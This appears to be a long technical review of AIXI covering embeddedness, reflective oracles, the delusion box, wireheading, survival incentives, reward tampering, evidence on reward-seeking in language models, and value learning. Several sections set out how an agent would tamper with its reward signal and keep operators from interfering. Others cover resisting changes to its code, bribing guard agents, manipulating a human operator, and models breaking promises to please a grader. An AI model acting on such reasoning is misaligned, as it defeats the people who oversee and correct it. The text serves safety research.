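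### What a small training error can hide

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that a network trained close to the lowest loss, but not all the way to it, keeps more of the ideal predictor's guarantee in typical environments than in rare ones. Let η be the network's excess loss in bits relative to the ideal mixture, summed over a whole sequence. If test environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, the average extra prediction error is at most proportional to η. In a single environment of complexity K, the extra error can be as large as η · 2^K, up to a constant factor.

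A rare opening passage is enough to produce the bad case. Suppose only one training sequence in a million begins with a certain passage, and a network predicts perfectly except that it guesses at random for the 10,000 bits after that passage. This adds at most 10,000 bits to the loss on one sequence in a million, or an average of 0.01 bits per sequence, which is easy to overlook in training. In an environment that always begins with the passage, the network makes 10,000 random guesses in a row, while the ideal mixture's total error would be at most proportional to K.

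Li and Teng bound the average error on a task that is at most C times as common in use as in training. The bound is the sum of a term proportional to log C and one proportional to C · η. They see this as a reason to add synthetic examples of important tasks that are rare in the original training data.

An agent that acts on its predictions can make the problem worse, because its actions determine which predictions matter. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) considers a network that learns from data collected under one policy and an agent that uses the network to plan under another. If the agent visits situations up to κ times as often as the first policy did, the extra error can reach the order of κ · η · 2^K, so the effects of rare environments and rarely tried actions can multiply.

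Planning makes such situations more likely. If the network overestimates the reward for an action that is almost absent from its data, the agent chooses that action. A dogmatic prior, by contrast, makes AIXI avoid untried actions that may be good.

Suwandi also proves a more useful bound for total rewards scaled between 0 and 1. The error in a policy's predicted value is at most the probability of entering a poorly covered situation, plus √(c · η · ln 2 / 2). A situation is poorly covered if the agent visits it more than c times as often as it was visited during data collection. With c = 100 and η = 0.001 bits, the second term is about 0.19. If the agent also has a 2 per cent chance of entering a poorly covered situation, its estimate could be wrong by up to about 0.21, which is enough to reverse many decisions.

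Applying this bound to a real system requires knowing η for the distribution the agent learned from. A low loss on a test set isn't enough, because it has to be compared with the loss of an ideal mixture that nobody can compute in the universal case. Suwandi notes that existing theories linking neural networks to Solomonoff induction don't establish the required accuracy for any deployed predictor. The bounds show how prediction errors would carry over to actions, but nobody can yet use them to measure how far any existing system is from AIXI.

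## AIXI as part of the world it acts on

Any computer that ran an approximation of AIXI would be a physical object, which someone could unplug, damage or upgrade. AIXI's equation does not represent this computer. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can compute AIXI's actions, so no hypothesis describes a world that contains an exact copy of AIXI. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, is far slower than the programs it considers, so none of them could reproduce it.

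The equation also puts the agent's reasoning outside the world. The agent receives percepts and sends out actions, but nothing in the environment can change the rule that turns percepts into actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's division between mind and matter. They compare it to a video game player who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

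### The anvil

Suppose a robot carries the computer that runs an AIXI-like agent, and the agent, which has never been damaged, drops an anvil on the computer to see what happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, calls this the anvil problem. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) defends this objection through a dialogue between a critic, who represents his and Yudkowsky's view, and a fictional supporter of AIXI.

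The critic argues that every hypothesis is about which percepts come next, so the agent has no natural way to expect its reasoning to end. If it has always operated in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory, and it may even expect a clearer view once its camera is removed.

The supporter suggests adding programs that halt, or a special output that means death. The critic replies that such a rule makes a program longer, and the agent has never seen the rule operate. Suppose one program continues the percepts as usual after the anvil falls, and another, 10 bits longer, ends all reward at that point. Both fit every history without an anvil equally well, so the prior odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first don't change. The agent will then drop the anvil if the first program predicts that this will raise its future reward by more than about 0.1 per cent.

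This argument assumes that the program in which nothing changes is the shorter one, which isn't obvious. A long and varied history might favour a program that simulates the robot's surroundings and reads off the camera's signal, and that program might need no extra rule to predict that a crushed camera gives no picture. In *The Problem with AIXI*, the critic concedes that after seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 an agent could well expect 2 and then endless zeros, but doubts that the experiences before a fatal accident would form such a tidy pattern. Neither side calculates any program lengths, which would depend on the choice of universal machine.

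The supporter also suggests that the programmers train the agent by lowering its reward a little whenever the robot lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. The critic objects that this teaches the agent only what its programmers consider deadly, so it won't fear a danger they would miss. Small punishments also leave open the possibility of a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. And the agent may notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is there.

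### The specialists' reply

Bensinger showed his criticisms to three AIXI researchers and posted their comments anonymously on the forum LessWrong. One researcher imagines AIXI running in a robot, on a chip that can somehow do the incomputable calculation. To this researcher, death is the same as receiving a fixed observation, such as blackness, and a fixed reward, perhaps the worst possible, from then on. A short program can produce that sequence, so AIXI already considers that possibility. AIXI might still drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is bad, but so might any learner, including a human.

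AIXI handles damage to its body in the same way. Suppose that after cycle 718, choosing action 1 has the effect of action 2. AIXI chooses action 1, sees the wrong arm move, and gives more weight to programs that include this change. The same applies to any computable change in the sensors. The specialist concludes that AIXI could repair and upgrade every part of the robot except the chip, which needs no upgrade.

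This is a good answer to the claim that AIXI cannot learn about its own body. One of Bensinger's readers strengthened it by imagining an agent that runs on several machines in different places that share data. The agent could discover that destroying any one machine ends its observations and actions there. Another reader asked why the agent would mind. It would have a reason to if losing a machine had also reduced its reward. Bensinger conceded that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

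Part of the dispute remains unresolved. An agent with one body can't learn from its own destruction, so it needs other evidence of the danger. People see others die and draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes themselves. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot do this because none of its hypotheses place it in that class. It could still learn that crushed machines stop sending signals. Whether it would apply that lesson to its own machine in time depends on its prior and its history, and nobody has shown whether it would.

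Changes to the reasoning itself are harder for the specialist to handle. Suppose a blow erases the last thousand cycles from the chip's memory, and the chip then runs AIXI on what is left. The robot's later actions are the ones AIXI would take given the wrong history, and no computable environment reproduces them exactly. The specialist sets incomputable changes aside, arguing that no agent could understand them, but a person can plan for losing a week's memories without being able to calculate every later choice. Under its equation, AIXI always plans as if it will remember everything.

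Bensinger's alternative, which he describes only informally, is an agent with "bridge hypotheses", or uncertain beliefs about how its own computation and experience correspond to physical events. AIXI instead has one fixed rule, that its percepts are whatever a program outputs.

### Trying to prove a failure

Wyeth and Hutter observe that people usually assume such failures without proving them. They study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world, which they call joint AIXI. This agent applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis must predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. When the agent considers an action, hypotheses that predicted that action gain weight.

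Wyeth and Hutter's test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and returns the chosen action as the percept. The usual mixture learns this easily, because a very short program can copy its input. They show that for some sequence of actions, the probability the joint predictor gives to the correct percept falls short of 1 by some fixed margin infinitely often, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero. For example, 44 shortfalls of 10 per cent would bring that probability below 1 per cent.

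The sequence of actions that causes this failure is incomputable. If a program generated the actions, the predictor's ordinary guarantee would cover actions and percepts together. The failure also disappears if the predictor rescales its probabilities at each step to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. The missing probability must therefore have gone to programs that stop producing output rather than to the wrong percept.

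The theorem is weaker than the claim it was meant to test because it assumes an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the troublesome sequence. The theorem uses an adversary because AIXI's own actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, which makes them difficult to analyze. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent behaves well in reasonable environments, or whether rescaling helps when the environment involves chance.

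### Two AIXIs

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are AIXI, each faces an environment that contains the other, so the true environment is missing from both players' hypotheses. The theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth therefore doesn't apply. The players might still predict each other well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

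*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. If the first player adds the second player's strategy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and its best strategy may change as a result. The second player then has to add this new strategy to its hypotheses, which may change its best strategy, and so on.

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means that each player gives positive probability to what the others actually do. The general problem they raised is how to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

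Small classes of strategies that contain best responses to their own members are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until another player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the other to defect at round 50 may do best by defecting slightly earlier, and that strategy is also in the class. But this class works only for one known game and a very narrow set of opponents.

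### An oracle that sometimes flips a coin

A larger class requires some way for agents to reason about one another without an endless regress. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a theory that treats other players as an ordinary part of the environment. They let programs consult an imaginary device, the reflective oracle, about whether some program outputs 1 with a probability above p, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

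The random answers prevent a familiar paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it is itself more likely to output A than B, and then output whichever the oracle calls less likely. An oracle that always gave a definite answer would always be wrong about this program. If the oracle instead answered "A" 70 per cent of the time, the program would output A only 30 per cent of the time, so the oracle should have answered "B" every time. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to give each answer half the time. The program then outputs A with a probability of exactly one half, which is the only case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

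Some programs run forever without producing any output. A reflective oracle assigns these programs an output distribution anyway, which fills in the missing probability. The choice of distribution is partly arbitrary, so many different reflective oracles exist.

The oracle also handles ties, which make exact AIXI harder to compute than approximate AIXI. To compare actions A and B, with values V(A) and V(B), the agent builds a program that outputs A with probability ½(V(A) − V(B) + 1) and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the oracle's answer may be random, but either action is optimal.

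Fallenstein and colleagues assume that all the agents have access to the oracle. They show that machines with this access can define rational agents whose environments contain other agents of the same kind. However, nobody can build the oracle, and the original proof that it exists gives no method for computing it.

### A class that contains its own best players

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A version of AIXI that uses this oracle can therefore include copies of itself among its hypotheses and still be limit computable. No one has proved that exact AIXI is limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider this "reflective AIXI" an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Reflective AIXI also covers the case of the erased memory, since an environment can use the oracle to compute what the agent would do with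 a shorter history.

The 2016 paper presented this as a solution to the grain-of-truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say it did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version. It concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know, where it needed Thompson sampling (acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis). Their 2025 paper closes the gap by proving that the strategies a program can compute with a given reflective oracle include a best response to a suitable mixture of all those strategies.

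They prove convergence for two kinds of player:

| Players | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Known, endlessly repeated, with every move visible | Play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Thompson sampling | Any computable game, with rules that may be unknown | The probability that each player's strategy is nearly the best response approaches 1 |

The players in the second row may start out unaware that anyone else exists. Their strategies can also be limit computable.

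Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved one by adding small random amounts to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies. The two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomise, and therefore either fail to predict each other or miss chances to exploit each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their class is countable, which rules out arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs until the two actions have exactly equal value. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing each side about half the time.

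Reflective AIXI requires all the players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for humans, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Reflective AIXI also doesn't solve the problem of exploration. In a game with unknown rules, the convergence result applies to agents that use Thompson sampling, and these agents may try an action that ruins them.

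### Predicting oneself along with the world

Reflective AIXI still treats its own policy as separate from its environment, although the environment may contain a copy of that policy. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google and elsewhere remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate both its actions and its percepts. As in joint AIXI, the agent treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in.

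The difference shows when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Suppose the rewards are as follows.

| The agent's action | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory, which Fallenstein and colleagues use, counts only the effects its action causes. It defects, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory, so it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, treating the action itself as evidence about the world. Suppose it assigns probability q to facing a copy of itself, whichever action it takes, and otherwise thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating then has an expected reward of 1 + q and defecting has 2 − q, so it cooperates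 when q is above one half.

Philosophers disagree about whether causal or evidential decision theory is right. One argument for defecting is that the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's. Defenders of cooperation can reply that two evidential players who recognise each other as copies earn 2 each, while two causal players earn 1 each.

The simplicity prior favours universes that contain similar agents. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two copies needs that description only once, while two unrelated agents might take 2,000 bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of its universe.

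The main convergence theorem assumes that the agent gives positive probability to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. The agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, then converge to the truth. This assumption is stronger than the corresponding one for ordinary AIXI, because the agent's prior helps determine how it acts and therefore which universe is the true one. Joint AIXI doesn't satisfy the assumption because no program generates its actions.

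To satisfy the assumption, Meulemans and colleagues construct a "reflective universal inductor", in which programs can query an oracle about the predictions of a mixture over all programs that use that same oracle. They prove that a consistent oracle exists, but the proof requires limiting how many queries a program can make before each bit of output. Agents in this version can therefore search only a fixed number of steps ahead, and beyond that they rely on predictions of their own behaviour, as Self-AIXI does. Under further assumptions, their behaviour still approaches that of an agent with unlimited planning. The paper also gives a second version of its agents that uses reflective oracles, which allow unlimited planning from the start.

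However, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good choices. The agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The theorem also describes long-run behavior, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid an anvil before learning that anvils are dangerous.

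### An upper bound for agents outside the world

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, and none of these objections changes that. The score depends only on an agent's actions in computable environments, so no physical machine can score higher than AIXI.

The measure leaves out some things that matter for a physical machine. It includes no environment that contains another AIXI, and none that erases part of AIXI's memory and lets it keep running. It also doesn't lower an agent's score for using more computation, although a real robot that planned for too long might run out of power. AIXI's top score therefore doesn't show that it would do best in such worlds. Reflective AIXI and the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues extend the theory to worlds with other agents like themselves, but they are still idealized agents with more computing power than any real machine. Wyeth and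 Hutter say that this makes it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat improvements to its own reasoning.

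## The delusion box: an AIXI that can control its own reward

AIXI can learn that its camera is broken, and its reward is part of the same input as the camera's picture. Some of the programs it uses to model its environment describe a world where it can change its own reward signal. If the evidence favours those programs, AIXI will act on them.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) explores this possibility with a thought experiment in which a device called the delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. In each cycle, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world returns and passes the result to the agent. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, and the agent has to discover that part of its action controls its own input. Nothing in the rest of the world can read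 the box's program.

The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. Researchers call such shortcuts wireheading. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) traces the name to rats that neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

### Four agents with the same box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does and differ only in how they score a history and how heavily they weight later scores.

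| Agent | Score | Weight of later scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives, from 0 to 1 | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 in the cycle when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each cycle of delay | Shows itself the shortest observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Replaces its observations with a predictable sequence |
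| Knowledge-seeking | Higher for histories that its prior made less probable | Only one fixed future cycle counts | Doesn't use it consistently |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the universal prior. Let p be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p per cycle, because a box that exists can deliver a reward of 1 every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes the maximum reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever

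p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If the agent can earn a reward of 0.5 per cycle without the delusion box, it uses the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that one exists, or about 91 per cent sure if it can earn 0.9.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for p to rise high enough. An AIXI that stops exploring might never find the box, so the argument applies only to an AIXI that has found it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, illustrates the incentive with a grid world where one tile lets the agent replace every reward with about 10^16.

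For the goal-seeking agent, satisfying the goal n cycles from now is worth 2^(−n). Suppose the real work takes ten cycles, but the box can satisfy the goal with three forged observations. Using the box then has the higher expected value if its probability is above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent makes errors in a complicated world, and it can avoid them by having the box output something predictable, such as endless zeros. The agent can start doing this early because learning that there is a box takes fewer errors than learning to predict everything else.

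The knowledge-seeking agent prefers a history that its prior made improbable, because such a history rules out the most hypotheses. The delusion box doesn't help it do this. If the agent programs the box to output zeros, every hypothesis that includes the box predicts zeros, so seeing them eliminates none of those hypotheses. Ten unpredictable bits from the real world could cut the total weight of the remaining hypotheses by a factor of about a thousand.

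This argument assumes that the box can't generate random bits, a condition that *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states explicitly. Random bits from the box would also make the history less probable, and the agent's score doesn't distinguish noise from knowledge of the world. Ring and Orseau make the argument only for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, while people will want agents for many purposes.

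None of these results is a theorem. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and support them with "arguments", which Hibbard describes as formal in style but incomplete as proofs. He also points out that the arguments work for any prior, so they aren't specific to AIXI.

### From reward to survival

Nothing in this setup can harm the agent, so it loses nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the world, where the environment can read and rewrite it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever code is there. This makes the agent mortal in the sense that it may stop pursuing its original goal if its code changes. For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which scores 1 in each cycle when its code is the original and 0 otherwise.

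The main claim of "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" is that the reward-seeking agent, given a delusion box, behaves exactly like the survival agent. The paper argues for this in a special case where the agent's code can change only into that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output zeros. The agent also receives information about the true reward through another part of its observation, so forging the reward hides nothing from it.

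An optimal agent that still has its own code sets the box to give a reward of 1, while the simpleton always gets 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact. The survival agent scores itself the same way, so the two agents make the same choices if they also have the same horizon and knowledge of the world. The designers' intended task then affects the agent's behavior only where it affects the safety of the code.

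The reinforcement-learning agent remains alert while using the delusion box, because it overwrites only its reward. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, but note that the agent can still reason and take in information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't watch for danger while using the box, because their delusions replace what they see of the world. A goal-seeking agent might seek safety first, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then turn the box on. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but only because it has to stay intelligent to learn.

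It is unclear how far the survival result extends beyond the special case. If the replacement program also kept the box at 1, the reward would stay at 1, and the original agent would have no reason to prevent the replacement. The result also assumes that the agent knows its world. Ring and Orseau think a learning agent should behave the same way in the limit, but Orseau's 2010 result shows that AIXI doesn't always converge to that behavior.

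Whether a reward-seeking agent tries to survive also depends on the scale of its rewards, which a designer might consider arbitrary. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider the programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing output, and interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death brings no further reward, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 forever. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent has reason to stay alive. If the designers subtract 2 from every reward, even a perfect delusion brings −1 per cycle, and death becomes the best outcome available. Martin and colleagues found that shifting the rewards can turn a "suicidal" agent into a "dogmatically self-preserving" one.

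### Two explanations for every past reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable agent could end up in a similar position with ordinary equipment. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The box removes the common worry that the designers might reward the wrong thing, because its number measures exactly what they want.

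The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been equal, so both hypotheses fit the whole history and keep their prior odds. To find out which is true, the agent has to make the numbers differ. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives the example of putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which eliminates the hypothesis about the box, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

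AIXI would try the paper for the same reason that it tries R in the two-program world.

Cohen goes through the assumptions behind the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. There are six:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
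3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that reward tracks the task.
4. It can test the difference at little cost.
5. Its range of actions is wide enough for some plan to give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can defeat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the paper. The other two lead to a stronger conclusion, that the agent would be a threat to human survival. After the agent has covered the camera with the paper showing a 1, it can still reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray, a person or something else will interfere. More energy always allows more protection, so the agent would compete with people for all of it.

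### When tampering pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose that doing the task earns r per cycle and that the test takes three cycles, which earn nothing. If reward tracks the signal, the agent then gets 1 in every remaining cycle. Otherwise it goes back to the task. With N cycles left and a probability p that reward tracks the signal, the expected total from testing is

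(N − 3) · (p + (1 − p) · r),

compared with N · r for staying with the task. In the table r is 0.6 except where it states otherwise.

| Situation | N | p | Stay with the task | Test, then tamper if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, both hypotheses plausible | 1,000 | 50% | 600 | 797.6 |
| Short horizon | 10 | 50% | 6 | 5.6 |
| Signal hypothesis very improbable | 1,000 | 0.1% | 600 | 598.6 |
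| Task already pays 0.999 per cycle | 1,000 | 50% | 999 | 996.5 |
| 50% chance that the operators respond to the test by switching the agent off for good | 1,000 | 50% | 600 | 398.8 |

Tampering is worthwhile only in the first row, but a longer horizon would make it worthwhile in the next three as well. With a 0.1 per cent chance that reward tracks the signal, the test is worthwhile if the agent has more than about 4,500 cycles left. If the task gives a reward of 0.999 per cycle, the test is worthwhile at 10,000 cycles, by 9,992 to 9,990.

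In the last row, more time doesn't help, and the agent would do better to stay with the task unless it could bring the chance of shutdown below about 25 per cent. Cohen accepts this but argues that an advanced agent would therefore look for a plan that also keeps people from interfering, because tampering that people can notice and stop is a poor plan for long-term reward.

### Objections to the assumptions

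Cohen says that rational planning isn't inevitable and that he has designed an agent for which the assumption fails. He also describes a pessimistic agent that considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome for it. For a plan as novel as taking control of its reward, one of those models will probably predict disaster. He still expects ordinary progress in the field to produce rational planners unless someone deliberately builds something else.

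Cohen concedes that the assumption about bias fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer that simulates a chessboard. The program would also struggle to design an experiment using only chess moves. Cohen expects the bias to shrink when an agent's work already requires a detailed model of computers and cameras, because the hypothesis about the signal then needs little extra description. For AIXI, the odds between the two hypotheses depend on the universal machine, and no one has calculated them for any realistic case.

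Designers could try to create the bias by staging the experiment themselves, holding up the paper and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the rival hypothesis needs only a small amendment, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He leaves open whether many such amendments could add up to a large enough bias.

With a short horizon, the experiment uses up a larger share of the reward the agent cares about. The agent also has less reason to defend against asteroids, because it cares little about the distant future. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to secure the next hour's reward. But he warns that if the agent can break the clock that ends the hour, what matters is how long that takes.

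Whether any plan could give an agent lasting control depends partly on engineering. Cohen proposes sealing the agent in an enclosure with a human operator and counting only the rewards it receives before the operator opens the door. The agent might still manipulate the operator for a better score, but nothing that happened outside afterwards would affect its reward. His interviewer points out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. This is some evidence that it is hard for humans, but the argument concerns a more capable agent.

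People could also use other advanced agents as guards. Cohen replies that a guard that also maximises reward could accept an offer of maximum reward forever in exchange for not interfering. This objection holds for reward-maximising guards, but not obviously for systems that imitate people and don't plan for reward. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems of that kind would probably not cause human extinction.

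### Whether training produces reward-seekers

The broadest objection, from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), is that most real learners may not be trying to maximise reward. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, and those are probably about rubbish. The robot may later understand exactly what the button does and still not want to press it. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot care less about rubbish. Turner grants that AIXI is different, because it maximises reward by definition. But he knows of no reason to think that AIXI is the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement, so he considers its behaviour irrelevant in practice.

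Turner also points to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. Cohen thinks this shows how slow evolution is. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations, including ones as new as sperm banks were for humans, and correct it before those situations arise. He also argues that an agent in a series of unfamiliar video games can't succeed unless it treats some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. The agent may be able to interfere with whatever observation it uses. Cohen's reply is persuasive for agents that must keep working out their task. Turner's account seems more plausible for a robot that only ever handles rubbish, because it doesn't need to do this.

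*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence on this dispute. It studied language models that an automated grader had scored during training. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the task, much like the two hypotheses about the camera. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

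They then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. With a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other copy. With an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Training can therefore make a model more sensitive to its beliefs about what earns reward. But choosing the answer a grader will reward is far less extreme than seizing control of the grader. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The upward trend varied between tests.

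### Loyal to the number

AIXI's case doesn't depend on how that dispute turns out, because its definition fixes what it maximises. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a convenient notation for what goes wrong. The inner reward, ř, is the true value of the current state of the world. The agent receives only the observed reward,

r = d(ř),

where d represents whatever has happened to the signal on the way. In the warehouse example, a supervisor might set ř at 0.7 because the shelves are 70 per cent full. With an honest sensor, d changes nothing and the agent receives 0.7. If the agent fixes the sensor at 1, it receives 1 even when the shelves are empty.

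The designer cares about ř, but only r appears in AIXI's equation. AIXI was maximising r when it filled the shelves and is still maximising r when it tampers with the sensor, so its final goal never changed. Maximising r serves the designer only while the designer controls r.

Understanding people better wouldn't fix this. AIXI might learn exactly what the designer wanted, but it would use that fact, like any other, to predict its reward. As it learns more, it also becomes more likely to find a way to control the reward signal. Hibbard's remedy is to replace the reward with a utility function that scores the agent's model of the world instead of its input.

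## AIXI with a chosen utility function in place of reward

A designer who doesn't trust the reward signal can try to write the goal into the agent. The agent then scores possible futures itself with a utility function, a fixed rule that assigns a number to each whole history or each state of the world. The rest of AIXI can stay the same. This is difficult because the designer has to write the rule before the agent has learned anything about its world.

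### Learning the goal from evidence

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed value learners, agents that start with many candidate utility functions and treat the right one as an unknown fact. Their designers only have to specify what counts as evidence about the right function, not the function itself.

Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Making tea is worth 1 if the owner wants tea, and making coffee is worth 0.6 if the owner wants coffee, because the robot makes coffee badly. The wrong drink is worth 0. Making tea without asking has an expected utility of 0.5. Asking first raises this to 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8, if asking doesn't itself lower utility. The robot asks for the same reason that AIXI tries R in the two-program world.

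This fails if the rule for interpreting evidence is poorly chosen. For example, if the robot always accepts the owner's answer as correct, it can hide the coffee so that the owner always answers "tea", and then it expects a utility of 1. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, identifies when agents that learn their values have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely.

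The problem also disappears in this example if the robot treats the owner's wish as a fact that hiding the coffee can't change. The answer "tea" is then no evidence of what the owner wants, because the owner would have given it even if they wanted coffee. The probability that the owner wants tea stays at one half, so the rigged question is worth only 0.5 and the honest question is best again. But the designers now need a correct account of how people's answers depend on their wishes and on the robot's behaviour, which may be as hard to write as the goal itself.

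### Scoring a learned model

In Hibbard's proposal, the designers state the goal in terms of an environment model that the agent will learn from its history. A fixed procedure searches this model for objects that match the designers' specification and scores their condition. In the warehouse, the score might be the fraction of shelf space that is full according to the model.

If the agent puts a picture of full shelves in front of the camera, its observations change, but a good model still represents the shelves as empty. The score has to depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, because a view of full shelves is good evidence that they are full if the agent has just stacked them, but no evidence if it has just put up the picture.

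Hibbard acknowledges that nobody knows the model when they define the agent, so the specification has to match objects in a model that doesn't exist yet. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that any error in the model becomes an error in the utility. If the model doesn't distinguish full boxes from empty ones, stacking empty boxes scores as well as stacking full ones. Hibbard proposes that the agent recalculate its model and its utility function as it learns more. These updates are part of the agent's definition, not actions it chooses, although it might calculate that skipping them would score higher under its current utility function.

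### A utility for every program

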